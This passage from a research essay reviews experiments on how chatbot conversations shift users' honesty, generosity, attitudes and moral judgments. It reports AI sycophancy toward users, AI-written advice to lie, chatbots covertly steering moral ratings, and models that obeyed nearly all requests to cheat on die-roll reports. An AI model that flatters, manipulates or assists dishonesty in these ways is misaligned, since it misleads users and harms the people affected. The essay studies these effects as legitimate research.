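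If people punish less after talking to a chatbot, they may have become kinder or more tolerant of selfishness. A study can distinguish these explanations by varying how the target behaved, since paying to hurt a generous person is hard to explain as anything but spite.

### The private die roll

Honesty is awkward to measure because people behave better when someone is watching. The die-roll task gets around this. The participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, and the researchers pay more for higher reports. They never learn what anyone rolled, but they do know that honest reports average 3.5. Suppose that a share p of the group always reports a 6 and everyone else is honest. Then

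mean report = 3.5 × (1 − p) + 6 × p = 3.5 + 2.5p

A mean of 4.0 implies that p = 0.2, so a fifth of the group would be reporting a 6 regardless of the roll.

A researcher can't tell from the mean which people always report a 6. In this group, a third of all reports are sixes. The people who always report a 6 account for 20% of all reports, and honest people who rolled a 6 account for another 13.3%. Those who always report a 6 also roll a real one a sixth of the time, so half of the reported sixes are true. A researcher who accused everyone who reported a 6 of lying would therefore be wrong half the time.

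The group also has to be large. Ten honest people will average 4.0 or more about one time in five by luck, while 200 honest people almost never will. Having each person roll more times makes blatant lying easier to detect, since an honest person reports ten sixes in a row only about once in 60 million attempts, but it won't reveal someone who occasionally turns a 3 into a 4. With one private roll per person, researchers can tell whether one group reported higher numbers than another, but not whether a particular user became less honest after talking to an AI.

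### AI advice to lie

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) used this task to test written advice from GPT-J, a small open-source model from 2021. The researchers paid people to write advice for someone about to roll the die, arguing either for honesty or for reporting a high number, and then trained GPT-J on these texts. Another 1,817 people read one short piece of advice or none, rolled a die in private and reported the result. A reported 1 was worth 50p and a reported 6 £3, but the researchers paid only one participant in ten.

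The table shows results for people who did not know whether a human or an AI had written their advice, along with p estimated in two ways. If the simple model above were right, the share of sixes would be 1/6 + 5p/6, and the two estimates should agree.

| | Mean report | p implied by the mean | Share of sixes | p implied by the sixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 3.98 | 0.19 | 20.7% | 0.05 |
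| AI advice to be honest | 4.00 | 0.20 | 21.9% | 0.06 |
| AI advice to lie | 4.59 | 0.44 | 32.4% | 0.19 |

The estimates don't agree, most clearly after the advice to lie. Many people must have exaggerated more modestly, perhaps by reporting a 4 or a 5 after rolling a 2. The estimate from the mean is still a useful minimum, because someone willing to lie can't raise their average report by more than 2.5. Leaving sampling error aside, at least 19% of people were willing to lie without advice, and at least 44% after an AI had encouraged it. The encouragement raised the mean report by about 0.4 SD.

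Advice to be honest had no detectable effect. Human-written advice produced the same pattern, and telling people the source of the advice made no difference. Perhaps people inclined to be honest needed no encouragement, while advice to lie gave an excuse to those who wanted one. Consistent with this, people who had read advice to lie rated over-reporting as more justifiable than those who had read advice to be honest (41 versus 28 on a 100-point scale). But they gave these ratings after reporting their rolls, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

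GPT-J is far weaker than current models, but its advice worked as well as ordinary people's, so its weakness matters less than it might seem. A bigger limitation is that participants read a single paragraph written to push them one way, whereas most people who consult an assistant have a conversation with one that hasn't been told to push them.

### Talking over a donation

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), about 420 people decided how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, while others decided without a chat. The researchers described the decision to the AI and told it to stay on topic, but their instructions didn't favor either choice.

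Participants thought the AI was more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. It was also more sycophantic, affirming what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for humans. But donations did not differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice.

This null result is only weak evidence that AI advice had no effect. The test statistic comparing AI advice with no advice implies a 95% interval for the difference in donations from about £10 less to about £1 more, so the AI may have changed nothing or may have cut donations by as much as a third. Maier and colleagues cite other evidence that the source of advice can matter. In work by Babin and Chauhan, human advice led to more prosocial choices in economic games than AI advice did.

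AI and human advice may have led to such similar donations because the advisers suggested similar amounts. When the AI named a figure, it suggested £36.70 on average, and the human advisers suggested £35.90. The AI adapted to the person it was talking to in these conversations, but when the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times.

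In the last of four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 2,888 people chatted by text and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. One group talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to win donations by explaining what a gift achieves. Another talked to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. A comparison group chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic.

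Relative to the comparison group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus (about 21p a person), and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, since it increased the share of people who gave anything by only 6 points more than the canvassers did. The canvassers worked in writing, which may not be their strongest medium.

The most obvious difference between the two experiments is that one AI was trying to get a donation and the other was only discussing one. A large effect from an AI that is trying to persuade is therefore poor evidence about an assistant that people consult on their own initiative. The experiments also differ in the charity, the sums and much else, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the AI's instructions.

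### Did changing minds change behavior?

Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments are the most direct test of whether conversations that change people's attitudes also change what they do. Several AI models tried to persuade UK adults to sign one of eight real petitions, while a comparison group chatted about a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (8,000 people) and by 19.7 points in the second (9,950). In the first experiment, people who had the persuasive conversations also gave an extra 4.9% of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. They also worked slightly harder at a dull clicking task that earned the organisation money, but this effect was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

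Conversations that changed attitudes more did not clearly produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. These correlations are very imprecise because they are based on so few points. A rough calculation gives a range from −0.5 to 0.55 for the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a moderate relationship could easily exist.

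The results for individual strategies are more convincing. Telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures (16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine the others). Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, and behavior mostly among those who already had.

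Something similar could well happen with apologies. A man who already believes he should call his sister to apologize may need only a push, and a questionnaire about his moral judgments would show no change even if he called. A flattering assistant might also remove his motivation to call without changing his judgment. These experiments don't directly contradict Sinclair and colleagues' case for ranking interventions by their effect on intentions, because the experiments measured attitudes, which are further from action than intentions are. But they show that it is risky to choose between versions of an assistant by their effect on attitudes alone.

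### Advice is different from delegation

Using an AI can also make people less honest, even if the AI doesn't persuade them of anything. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had participants either report ten die rolls themselves or delegate the reporting to a simple program. Of those who reported for themselves, 95% were honest. When participants specified what the program should report for each possible roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

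Köbis and colleagues attribute the drop in honesty to the dial letting people profit from cheating without having to tell a machine to cheat. That seems plausible, but only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so part of the drop may come from people who tend to choose a middle setting.

When people gave instructions in ordinary language, they did not ask machines to cheat on the die rolls detectably more often than they asked other humans to. But the machines were much more likely to obey. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the fully dishonest requests and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%, while human agents often refused even though obeying would have earned them money. These models are old, and current ones may obey at quite different rates.

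If people cheat more when they have access to an AI, the AI may have changed their view of cheating or just made cheating easier. Only the change of view is an effect of conversation on the user's disposition. To isolate it, a study should have everyone perform the final act themselves, with no AI available.

Köbis and colleagues also showed the rolls on a screen, so they could check each report and classify each person, which is impossible with a private die. The drawback is that people tend to report more honestly in this version, presumably because they realise someone can check.

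### Do these tasks predict ordinary conduct?

The die roll has a fairly good record as a measure of dishonesty. Leib and colleagues, in their die-roll study, and Köbis and colleagues both cite research linking die-roll results to dishonesty elsewhere, including fare-dodging on public transport, unexcused absence from work, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices.

The sharing and cooperation games have done worse. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, compared people's choices in several games with their behavior in the field and their reports of past behavior. The game choices explained both poorly. In their review of earlier research, only 39.7% of the correlations between laboratory and field behavior were statistically significant. The average correlation was 0.14, which means that game choices accounted for about 2%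 of the variation in field behavior. Games that closely resemble the field behavior may do better. In research on charitable giving, the same people's behavior inside and outside the laboratory was correlated, although they behaved more prosocially in the laboratory.

Part of the problem is that a single choice or act is a poor guide to how someone usually behaves. In the standard formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the field measure)

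where reliability is how well a measure correlates with a repeat of itself. If both reliabilities were 0.4, an observed correlation of 0.14 would reflect a true one of 0.35. That is only an illustration of how much a single occasion can hide.

A game that is bad at telling generous people from selfish ones could still show the effect of a conversation, if the conversation changed everyone's behavior by a similar amount in the game and outside it. Researchers would have to test that separately, by giving several groups the same conversation and measuring behavior in games for some groups and real conduct for others. None of the AI experiments described here did so.

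Small stakes are another worry, because it is easy to be generous with £1 received ten minutes earlier. Maier and colleagues used a larger sum, £97, but participants were dividing a prize that they would probably never win. An apology also requires effort and humility more than money, so a larger payment wouldn't necessarily make a game a better stand-in for an apology.

Participants also have to believe that their choices have real consequences. Some researchers tell people that a donation is real when it isn't. The choice is as informative as a real one if participants believe this, but those who suspect a trick are in effect answering a hypothetical question. Even a truthful assurance may not convince people. Maier and colleagues told everyone that their study involved no deception, yet only 64% of the people who chatted with a human adviser believed that the adviser was human. Studies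 that use donations should therefore ask people afterwards whether they thought the money would reach the charity.

### A larger gift or a more generous person

In the fundraising experiment, the AI was very good at winning a donation, but there is no sign that it left people more generous. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a new £1 bonus and another chance to donate to Save the Children. They could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. This was an easy test of whether the effect would last, because the charity and the amount were the same as before.

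In the petition experiments, participants could leave the money they had raised with the organisation behind the petition or move it to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. After a persuasive conversation, they were 11.3 points more likely to leave it. The total going to good causes is the same either way, so this outcome measures loyalty to one organisation rather than generosity.

To test whether a conversation made people more generous in general, a study would have to ask them later for something the AI had never mentioned, preferably a different kind of help. For example, if the conversation was about a children's charity, participants could decide a month later whether to spend ten unpaid minutes helping another participant with a task. If they gave more to the charity but then helped less, the conversation would only have redirected their generosity.

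### Measuring repair directly

None of these tasks involves repairing a relationship. Cheng and colleagues had people discuss real conflicts, but the conflicts were in the past and the outcome measure was a rating. A direct measure would need an ongoing quarrel and evidence of what happened next, ideally from the other person involved.

In the case of the missed birthday dinner, the researchers would recruit both the brother and the sister before randomly assigning him to one kind of conversation. Asking him for her contact details afterwards could make the groups no longer comparable, because a man might be less willing to share them if the assistant had just told him he was right. Two weeks later, without knowing which kind of conversation he had, she would report whether he had been in touch, who made contact first, whether he apologised and whether he did anything to make up for it. He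 would answer the same questions so the researchers could see where their accounts differ.

It would also help to record something the brother does on the day of the session. At the end, he could write his sister a message and choose whether to send it. Independent readers could then judge whether this message to a real person accepts responsibility.

The sister's report also has problems. She may be too angry to notice a clumsy apology, or too eager for peace to admit that she never received one. Knowing about the study might lead her to expect a call or make one herself. Pairs who agree to take part are probably on better terms than most people who are quarrelling. Researchers would have to exclude relationships in which contact could be dangerous. They would also need a separate judgment of who was at fault, as with the ratings of repair.

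Such a study would be expensive. If half of the comparison group apologised and flattery reduced that by 7 percentage points, researchers would need roughly 800 pairs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That reduction is about the 0.14 SD guessed earlier for real apologies. They would need fewer pairs if they chose quarrels in which an apology is clearly due but has not yet been made, provided an assistant's opinion matters most in those cases.

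## Choosing the comparison

In the live-chat study by Cheng and colleagues, participants who discussed a real conflict with a flattering model averaged about 4.2 out of 7 on the repair score, and those who had a critical model averaged about 4.7. This comparison can't show whether the flattering model made people more or less willing to repair the conflict, because we don't know what they would have scored without a chat. If they would have averaged 4.0, both models made people more willing, but the flattering one had a smaller effect. If they would have averaged 4.7, the flattering model made people less willing and the critical one made no difference. If they would have averaged 5.0, both models made people less willing, and the flattering one had a larger effect.

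### Seven things to compare with

| What the other group gets | Question researchers can answer |
|---|---|
| A disapproving model | How far can a model's stance move people, from one extreme to the other? |
| A neutral model | What does taking the user's side add? |
| The default product | Would a changed assistant affect people differently from the one they use now? |
| A human adviser | Is asking an AI better or worse than asking a person? |
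| Static information, such as a leaflet | Does conversation add anything to the facts and arguments? |
| An unrelated chat | Does the content matter, or would any chat with an AI do the same? |
| No chat | Does the conversation change anything at all? |

The right comparison depends on the decision it will inform. A company deciding whether to release a less flattering assistant should compare it with the current one. Someone deciding whether to take a quarrel to a chatbot needs to know how that compares with the alternatives, which are probably talking to a friend or waiting until the next day.

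People in a no-chat control group usually go straight to the next screen, so those in the chat group also get a few more minutes to think. Giving the control group an unrelated chat evens out the time, but a pleasant conversation could by itself put people in a generous mood. Static information is a fair comparison only if it contains the same arguments as the conversation, which is hard to arrange when the AI adapts to each user. One solution is to have each person in the comparison group read the transcript of someone else's chat.

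The estimated effect of talking to an AI can depend on the comparison group, even within one experiment. In Maier and colleagues' lottery-prize experiment, people who talked to an AI gave £4.60 less to charity than those who got no advice, but only £2.50 less than those who talked to another participant. Neither difference was statistically significant.

### Neutral replies are hard to write

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group and report that people often read "neutral" replies as implicitly affirming. This is plausible. A man who asks whether he was wrong to skip his sister's birthday dinner, and gets a balanced summary of both points of view, may mostly notice that the assistant didn't say he was wrong.

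"Neutral" can also mean several things. A model could decline to give a verdict, offer equally many arguments for each side, or give the verdict the facts support. If the man was plainly in the wrong, the third kind of reply will be critical of what he did. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering assistant with a neutral one in their three-week experiment, so the comparison is possible, but a study needs to check how its own participants read the neutral replies.

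The default product is not neutral either. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, with no special instructions, and versions told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, to flatter the user mildly or to flatter the user strongly. On three sets of two-option questions, where a neutral model would side with the user half the time, the default version did so 72% to 80% of the time. They also gave each version 1,591 pairs of posts that described the same conflict from opposite sides. The default version told both parties that they were not at fault in 25% of the pairs. The strongly flattering version did so in 63%, and even the version that put accuracy first did so in 19%.

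Cheng and colleagues checked that their flattering model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, and that their critical model did not. Their study therefore roughly compares current products with a far more disapproving model. This gives a reasonable estimate of how much people's judgments would change if assistants took the other side, but not of how much harm assistants have done to people who would otherwise have talked to nobody.

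### Flattery or criticism?

A study that compares only a flattering chatbot with a critical one can't show whether flattery pushed people one way or criticism pushed them the other. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found signs of both in three experiments with 3,285 participants, covering four political topics and four language models. The comparison conditions included a chat about dogs and cats, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with disagreeable ones made them less so. The sycophantic chatbots also raised people's opinion of their own intelligence and empathy relative to the average person.

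However, these chatbots had instructions to take a side. Conlon and Schwardmann, summarising the same experiments, note that standard models did not affect political attitudes and that explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable models changed them only sometimes.

Naveed and Fain's participants show a similar pattern. Two hundred Americans each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. People moved further from the neutral midpoint in 26% to 28% of discussions with the default and the two flattering versions, but in only 19% of discussions with the accuracy-first version. They also lost confidence in their opinion more often with the accuracy-first version (13.9% of discussions, against 3.6% with the default), though the difference in confidence losses across the four versions was borderline after correction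 for multiple tests (p = 0.056). Judging by these figures, the accuracy-first version differed most from the others, and adding flattery to the default changed little. The study had no group without a chat, so the default model's own effect remains unknown.

### An experiment with a no-chat group

Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary model, a more flattering one and no chat in the same experiment. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 US adults and gave each of them ten decision tasks from a set of thirty. The set included the dictator game, the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma, along with tasks unrelated to morality, such as estimating a tax bill or splitting $1,000 between savings and shares. The researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision per person, so most of the choices could cost participants real money.

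In each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, for example toward sending a substantial amount or toward sending little or nothing. A random draw then determined whether they decided straight away or first talked for about three minutes with a baseline chatbot or a more flattering one. Each participant went through all three conditions, on different tasks. The baseline chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, was told to be friendly and brief. The more flattering one had an extra instruction that began "Help them feel confident in the way they're leaning".

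Even the baseline chatbot favored the user's side, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the way the user was leaning, compared with 77% for the more flattering version. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, and all of them favored the user's side too. About three-quarters were less one-sided than the baseline, and all were less one-sided than the more flattering version. The baseline is therefore a fair stand-in for current products, though slightly more flattering than most.

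To measure whether chatting pushed people further in the direction they were leaning, the researchers labelled one option in each task "up" and the other "down", and calculated the divergence:

D = mean choice of people leaning up − mean choice of people leaning down

Without a chat, D averaged about 1.03 SD. The baseline chatbot reduced it by 0.22 SD, or about a fifth. People leaning up came down by 0.11 SD, and people leaning down went up by 0.10 SD. If flattery strengthens people's inclinations, the conversation should have increased D instead. With the more flattering chatbot, D was about the same as with no chat (a difference of 0.035 SD, p = 0.34), so the extra flattery cancelled the convergence without producing divergence.

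Here the conclusion depends on the comparison. The more flattering chatbot kept people almost 0.2 SD further apart than the baseline chatbot did, but it had no detectable effect compared with no chat. A study that compared only the two chatbots would have correctly found that flattery pushes people apart. Many readers would then have concluded that people were better off without the flattering chatbot, which these choices don't support.

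Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% wrongly predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would increase divergence. They were asked about sycophancy just before they made the prediction, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the error.

The 0.22 SD is probably somewhat too high. Three of the thirty tasks offered only two options, such as cooperating or defecting. If a chat changes the choice of someone who already leans toward cooperating, it can only move him toward the other group, so even a chat that merely confused people would produce convergence. When the researchers replaced those choices with participants' confidence that the "up" option was best, the convergence shrank to 0.13 or 0.14 SD but remained clearly different from zero. Confusion also can't easily explain why, in tasks with a correct answer, people got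 closer to it after a baseline chat.

The one effect of flattery relative to no chat was on confidence. People who leaned in opposite directions grew further apart, by 0.12 SD, in how confident they were that their side was right, but their choices did not grow further apart. This fits what Rathje and colleagues found about certainty, and Batista and Griffiths' prediction that flattered users become surer of what they already believe. A study that measured only confidence would have reported that the flattering chatbot polarizes people.

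### Convergence is not generosity

Convergence does not show that moral behavior has improved, because D does not measure the average. In a hypothetical dictator game, people leaning toward a substantial gift send $1.80 without a chat, and people leaning toward little or nothing send $0.60. After a chat they send $1.65 and $0.75, so D falls from $1.20 to $0.90. If the two groups are equally large, the average gift is $1.20 both times.

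The next table adds two more invented chats that produce exactly the same convergence.

| | Leaning generous | Leaning selfish | D | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | $1.80 | $0.60 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Chat A | $1.65 | $0.75 | $0.90 | $1.20 |
| Chat B | $1.50 | $0.60 | $0.90 | $1.05 |
| Chat C | $1.80 | $0.90 | $0.90 | $1.35 |

Chat B only made generous people stingier, and chat C only made stingy people more generous. In general, if a chat changes the choices of people leaning up by u and those of people leaning down by d, and a share q of people lean up, then

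change in D = u − d

change in the average = q × u + (1 − q) × d

The second formula includes the size of the groups. If 70% of people lean generous, chat A lowers the average gift from $1.44 to $1.38, even though it moves the two groups by equal amounts: the generous group gives 15 cents less and the other group gives 15 cents more.

### Giving and cooperation in the moral tasks

Conlon and Schwardmann built their analysis around D and don't tabulate the average gift or cooperation rate for each task. But an appendix table reports u and d for the eight tasks they classified as moral, which is enough for a rough estimate. In six of the eight, "up" is the more generous, cooperative or honest option: giving in the dictator game, contributing to the common pot, cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, telling a customer the truth about a poor investment, sharing a contest winner's prize with the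 loser, and spending public money to cure a disease.

| Effect relative to no chat, in SD | People leaning up (u) | People leaning down (d) | Change in D | Change in average, if half lean each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline chatbot | +0.03 | +0.10 | −0.07 | +0.06 |
| More flattering chatbot | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.08 | +0.10 |

All four group effects are positive. The last column is calculated from the published estimates, and the standard errors imply 95% intervals of roughly −0.01 to 0.13 for the baseline chatbot and 0.03 to 0.17 for the more flattering one. Talking to either chatbot probably made people slightly more prosocial in these tasks, or at least didn't make them less so, and there is no sign that the extra flattery made them more selfish.

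This average combines tasks that measure different things, so the true effect on gifts alone could well be different. One of the other two tasks, about a policy that raises both incomes and prices, has no obviously generous side. In the other, about carbon offsets, a wording mistake meant that people who leaned "up" valued the offset less, so a shift up counts as less prosocial. For the prisoner's dilemma and the investment task, the numbers measure people's confidence that the "up" option was best instead of the choice itself.

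The convergence is also less certain for moral tasks than the headline suggests. The change in D for these tasks is not significantly different from zero, with an interval from about −0.21 to 0.07 SD for the baseline chatbot, although Conlon and Schwardmann correctly report no significant difference between moral and other tasks. This interval does exclude the experts' average forecast for moral tasks, a divergence of 0.13 SD.

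Flattery reduces people's readiness to repair a quarrel but not their generosity in a game, most likely because it pushes people the way they already lean. In a quarrel, nearly everyone leans toward their own side. In these tasks, only about half leaned toward the selfish option, and those who leaned toward the generous one became more generous when a chatbot praised them for it (the +0.14 in the table). More surprisingly, people who leaned toward the selfish option didn't become more selfish. Thinking about the recipient for three minutes may have some effect even when the chatbot is on your side, or the estimate may just be noisy, since its interval extends down to about −0.04.

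### How flattering advice can bring people together

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people learn something from the chatbot and allow for its flattery. Two of their published transcripts, both from people who leaned toward contributing little in the public goods game, show what there is to learn. The baseline chatbot explained that contributing leaves the giver out of pocket, but it also pointed out that the group gains and suggested a moderate contribution. That participant put in $1.61 of $3. The more flattering chatbot told the other participant to trust his experience that people are ungenerous, and he put in nothing. (Two transcripts can illustrate an explanation but not confirm it.)

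They also offer a small mathematical model. The chatbot has an honest estimate of the best choice and shades it toward the user's leaning. The user knows that chatbots do this, subtracts the amount of flattery he expects, and averages what is left with his own view, giving the chatbot's advice a weight w between 0 and 1. The result is

change in D = w × [2 × (actual flattery − expected flattery) − D without a chat]

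Chat A fits this model. Suppose the chatbot's honest estimate of the right gift is $1.20, but it shifts its advice by 20 cents to flatter users, suggesting $1.40 to generous people and $1.00 to selfish ones. Both groups expect this, correct the advice back to $1.20, and give it a weight of a quarter. The generous group then sends ¾ × $1.80 + ¼ × $1.20 = $1.65, and the selfish group sends $0.75. If the chatbot unexpectedly flatters by 80 cents instead, it suggests $2.00 and $0.40. People correct for only 20 cents and get $1.80 and $0.60, the amounts they started with, which is roughly what happened with the more flattering chatbot.

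Batista and Griffiths reached a more pessimistic conclusion because their sycophantic chatbot passes on no independent information and their user doesn't discount what it offers. Which model is more realistic depends on the topic. An assistant has a good deal of independent information about tax brackets, but its only information about a man's quarrel with his sister is what he has typed, so he can learn much less from it after discounting the flattery.

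The evidence for discounting is indirect, because Conlon and Schwardmann didn't ask participants how much flattery they expected. They point out that people who use AI at least weekly converged more after a baseline chat than less frequent users (0.26 against 0.10 SD, p = 0.02), as one would expect if experience teaches people to discount flattery. But the weekly users also found the chats considerably more useful, so they may just trust the chatbot more. In the formula, more trust means a larger weight w, which also produces more convergence.

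There is better evidence that people respond to the information. Convergence was greater when the chatbot stated more checkable facts and smaller when more of its arguments favored the user. The balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than the amount of praise the chatbot gave them. Rathje and colleagues likewise attribute the increase in extremity to a one-sided presentation of facts.

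### Do users prefer flattery?

The two research groups also seem to disagree about whether people want flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering replies as better and were more inclined to use the chatbot again, and they warn that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked the more flattering chatbot slightly less. Participants rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on 5-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot again (p < 0.10 for the last result). Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that the market isn't pushing companies toward more flattery.

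Most of this disagreement comes from the studies' different comparisons. Each study tested a model about as approving as current products. Cheng and colleagues compared theirs with a disapproving model, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared theirs with an even more approving one. People could easily prefer today's level of flattery to both alternatives. If so, companies would have no commercial reason to make their assistants more or less flattering.

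Naveed and Fain's study covers the whole range, and its results fit this account. On 5-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the default on respect, 0.64 lower on satisfaction and 0.52 lower on trust. Neither flattering version's ratings differed significantly from the default's, though both scored slightly below it on satisfaction. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest preference in either direction. Rathje and colleagues' result is also compatible with this account, since their participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones. They saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

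Other differences between the studies could have contributed. Cheng and colleagues asked about real quarrels, where being told you were right is a relief, but few people need that comfort about a tax estimate. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were also less interested in talking to an AI about the moral tasks than about the others. Each of them tried both chatbots, so they could compare flattery with an alternative, and they knew that their choice of chatbot might have real consequences. Cheng and colleagues' participants saw only one kind of reply and answered a hypothetical question about returning.

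Some users object to flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions about ChatGPT and found serious concerns about sycophancy in about 9.5% of them, including worries that constant validation encourages people to cut off relationships. But people who post about a chatbot's flattery have noticed it, so their posts are weak evidence of what the average user wants.

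It is still unclear what people dislike about the less flattering models. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed tone and agreement together, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone more than its opinions. Rathje and colleagues found that validation made conversations enjoyable while one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, which suggests that a model could validate users without giving them one-sided facts. However, people rated the critical model in Cheng and colleagues' live chats lower even though it was polite and empathetic. That model condemned whatever the user had done, so a friendly model that criticises people only when they deserve it might do better.

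## Following people over time

Most experiments on AI conversations end within an hour, but a change only counts as a change in disposition if it lasts. Researchers can follow people over time in two ways, which are easy to confuse. They can question participants again weeks after a single conversation, which measures how quickly its effect fades. They can also have participants talk to an assistant repeatedly for weeks, which shows whether effects build up. But if the final survey comes straight after the last conversation, it can't show whether the change lasts once people stop using the assistant.

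### One conversation or twenty

Some arithmetic shows how different the answers can be. Suppose each daily conversation shifts a person's judgment by e, and a share k of any shift survives until the next day. Straight after the nth conversation, the total shift is

e × (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k)

If the immediate effect of one conversation, e, is 0.1 SD and 90% of it survives each day, 20 daily conversations add up to 0.88 SD. A single conversation leaves only 0.02 SD after two weeks, which no affordable study could detect. If only half the effect survives each day, the total effect of daily use never exceeds 0.2 SD. So a null result two weeks after one conversation is compatible with daily use having a large effect or almost none.

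The formula assumes that the twentieth conversation has as much influence as the first, which may well be wrong. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran both designs side by side in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, a model anyone can download, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The more relationship-seeking versions showed more personality and emotion and tried to form a bond with the user. In one trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

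After four weeks, people with a relationship-seeking version of an AI wanted future AI companionship more than people with a relationship-avoiding version, by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. A month after a single conversation, the difference was 1.3 points and not significant. Belief that AI really is conscious followed the same pattern, with a difference of 4.9 points after four weeks and 0.9 after one conversation. But the novelty wore off. People found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging at first, and only 4 points more by the twentieth session.

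Kirk and colleagues caution that they did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other. The daily users had also just been talking to the AI when they answered, while the others had last done so a month earlier, so differences between the groups could come from how recently people used the AI rather than how often. A third group, with a single conversation at the end of the month, would separate these two explanations. Following the daily users for another month without the AI would show whether the effects lasted.

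An effect on behavior can matter even if the feelings behind it fade. A man who calls his sister to apologise after talking to an AI has still apologised, even if he feels wronged again by the weekend. In Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2,302 UK adults each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a comparison group discussed hobbies. Those who discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the comparison group straight afterwards. That difference was gone two to three weeks later, but by then about 75% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice.

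The 75% who said they had followed the chatbot's advice were reporting on themselves, and 60% of the people who had talked about hobbies said the same. Some of them may have been agreeing out of politeness. The gap of about 16 points is more informative than the 75%, but the two groups received different kinds of advice, and some of it was probably much easier to follow.

### A moral judgment two weeks later

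In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for lasting changes in moral judgments. They recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, who rated eight short scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

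After rating each scenario, participants talked for five minutes to a chatbot running on a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the scenario and covertly tried to change the participant's rating. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether dogs or cats make better pets. Participants then rated the scenario again, and 47 of them rated all eight a third time 14 to 16 days later.

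The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random.

| Average rating | Before the chat | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
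| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot changed people's moral values for at least two weeks, and that the effect strengthened over that time. The claim that it strengthened relies on inconsistent standardised effect sizes (the largest is 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the main text). In raw points, ratings moved a further 0.17 and 0.23 between the second and third occasions, and neither change was significant. The claim that the effect lasted deserves more attention, because a problem with the design could produce similar results even if the chatbot persuaded no one.

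### Why extreme ratings drift back

When someone gives an unusually high rating, part of the reason is often temporary. They may have been in a bad mood or misread the scenario. The next time they answer, the temporary part has probably gone, so their rating tends to be closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If first and second ratings are equally spread out and correlate at r, then

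expected second rating = mean + r × (first rating − mean)

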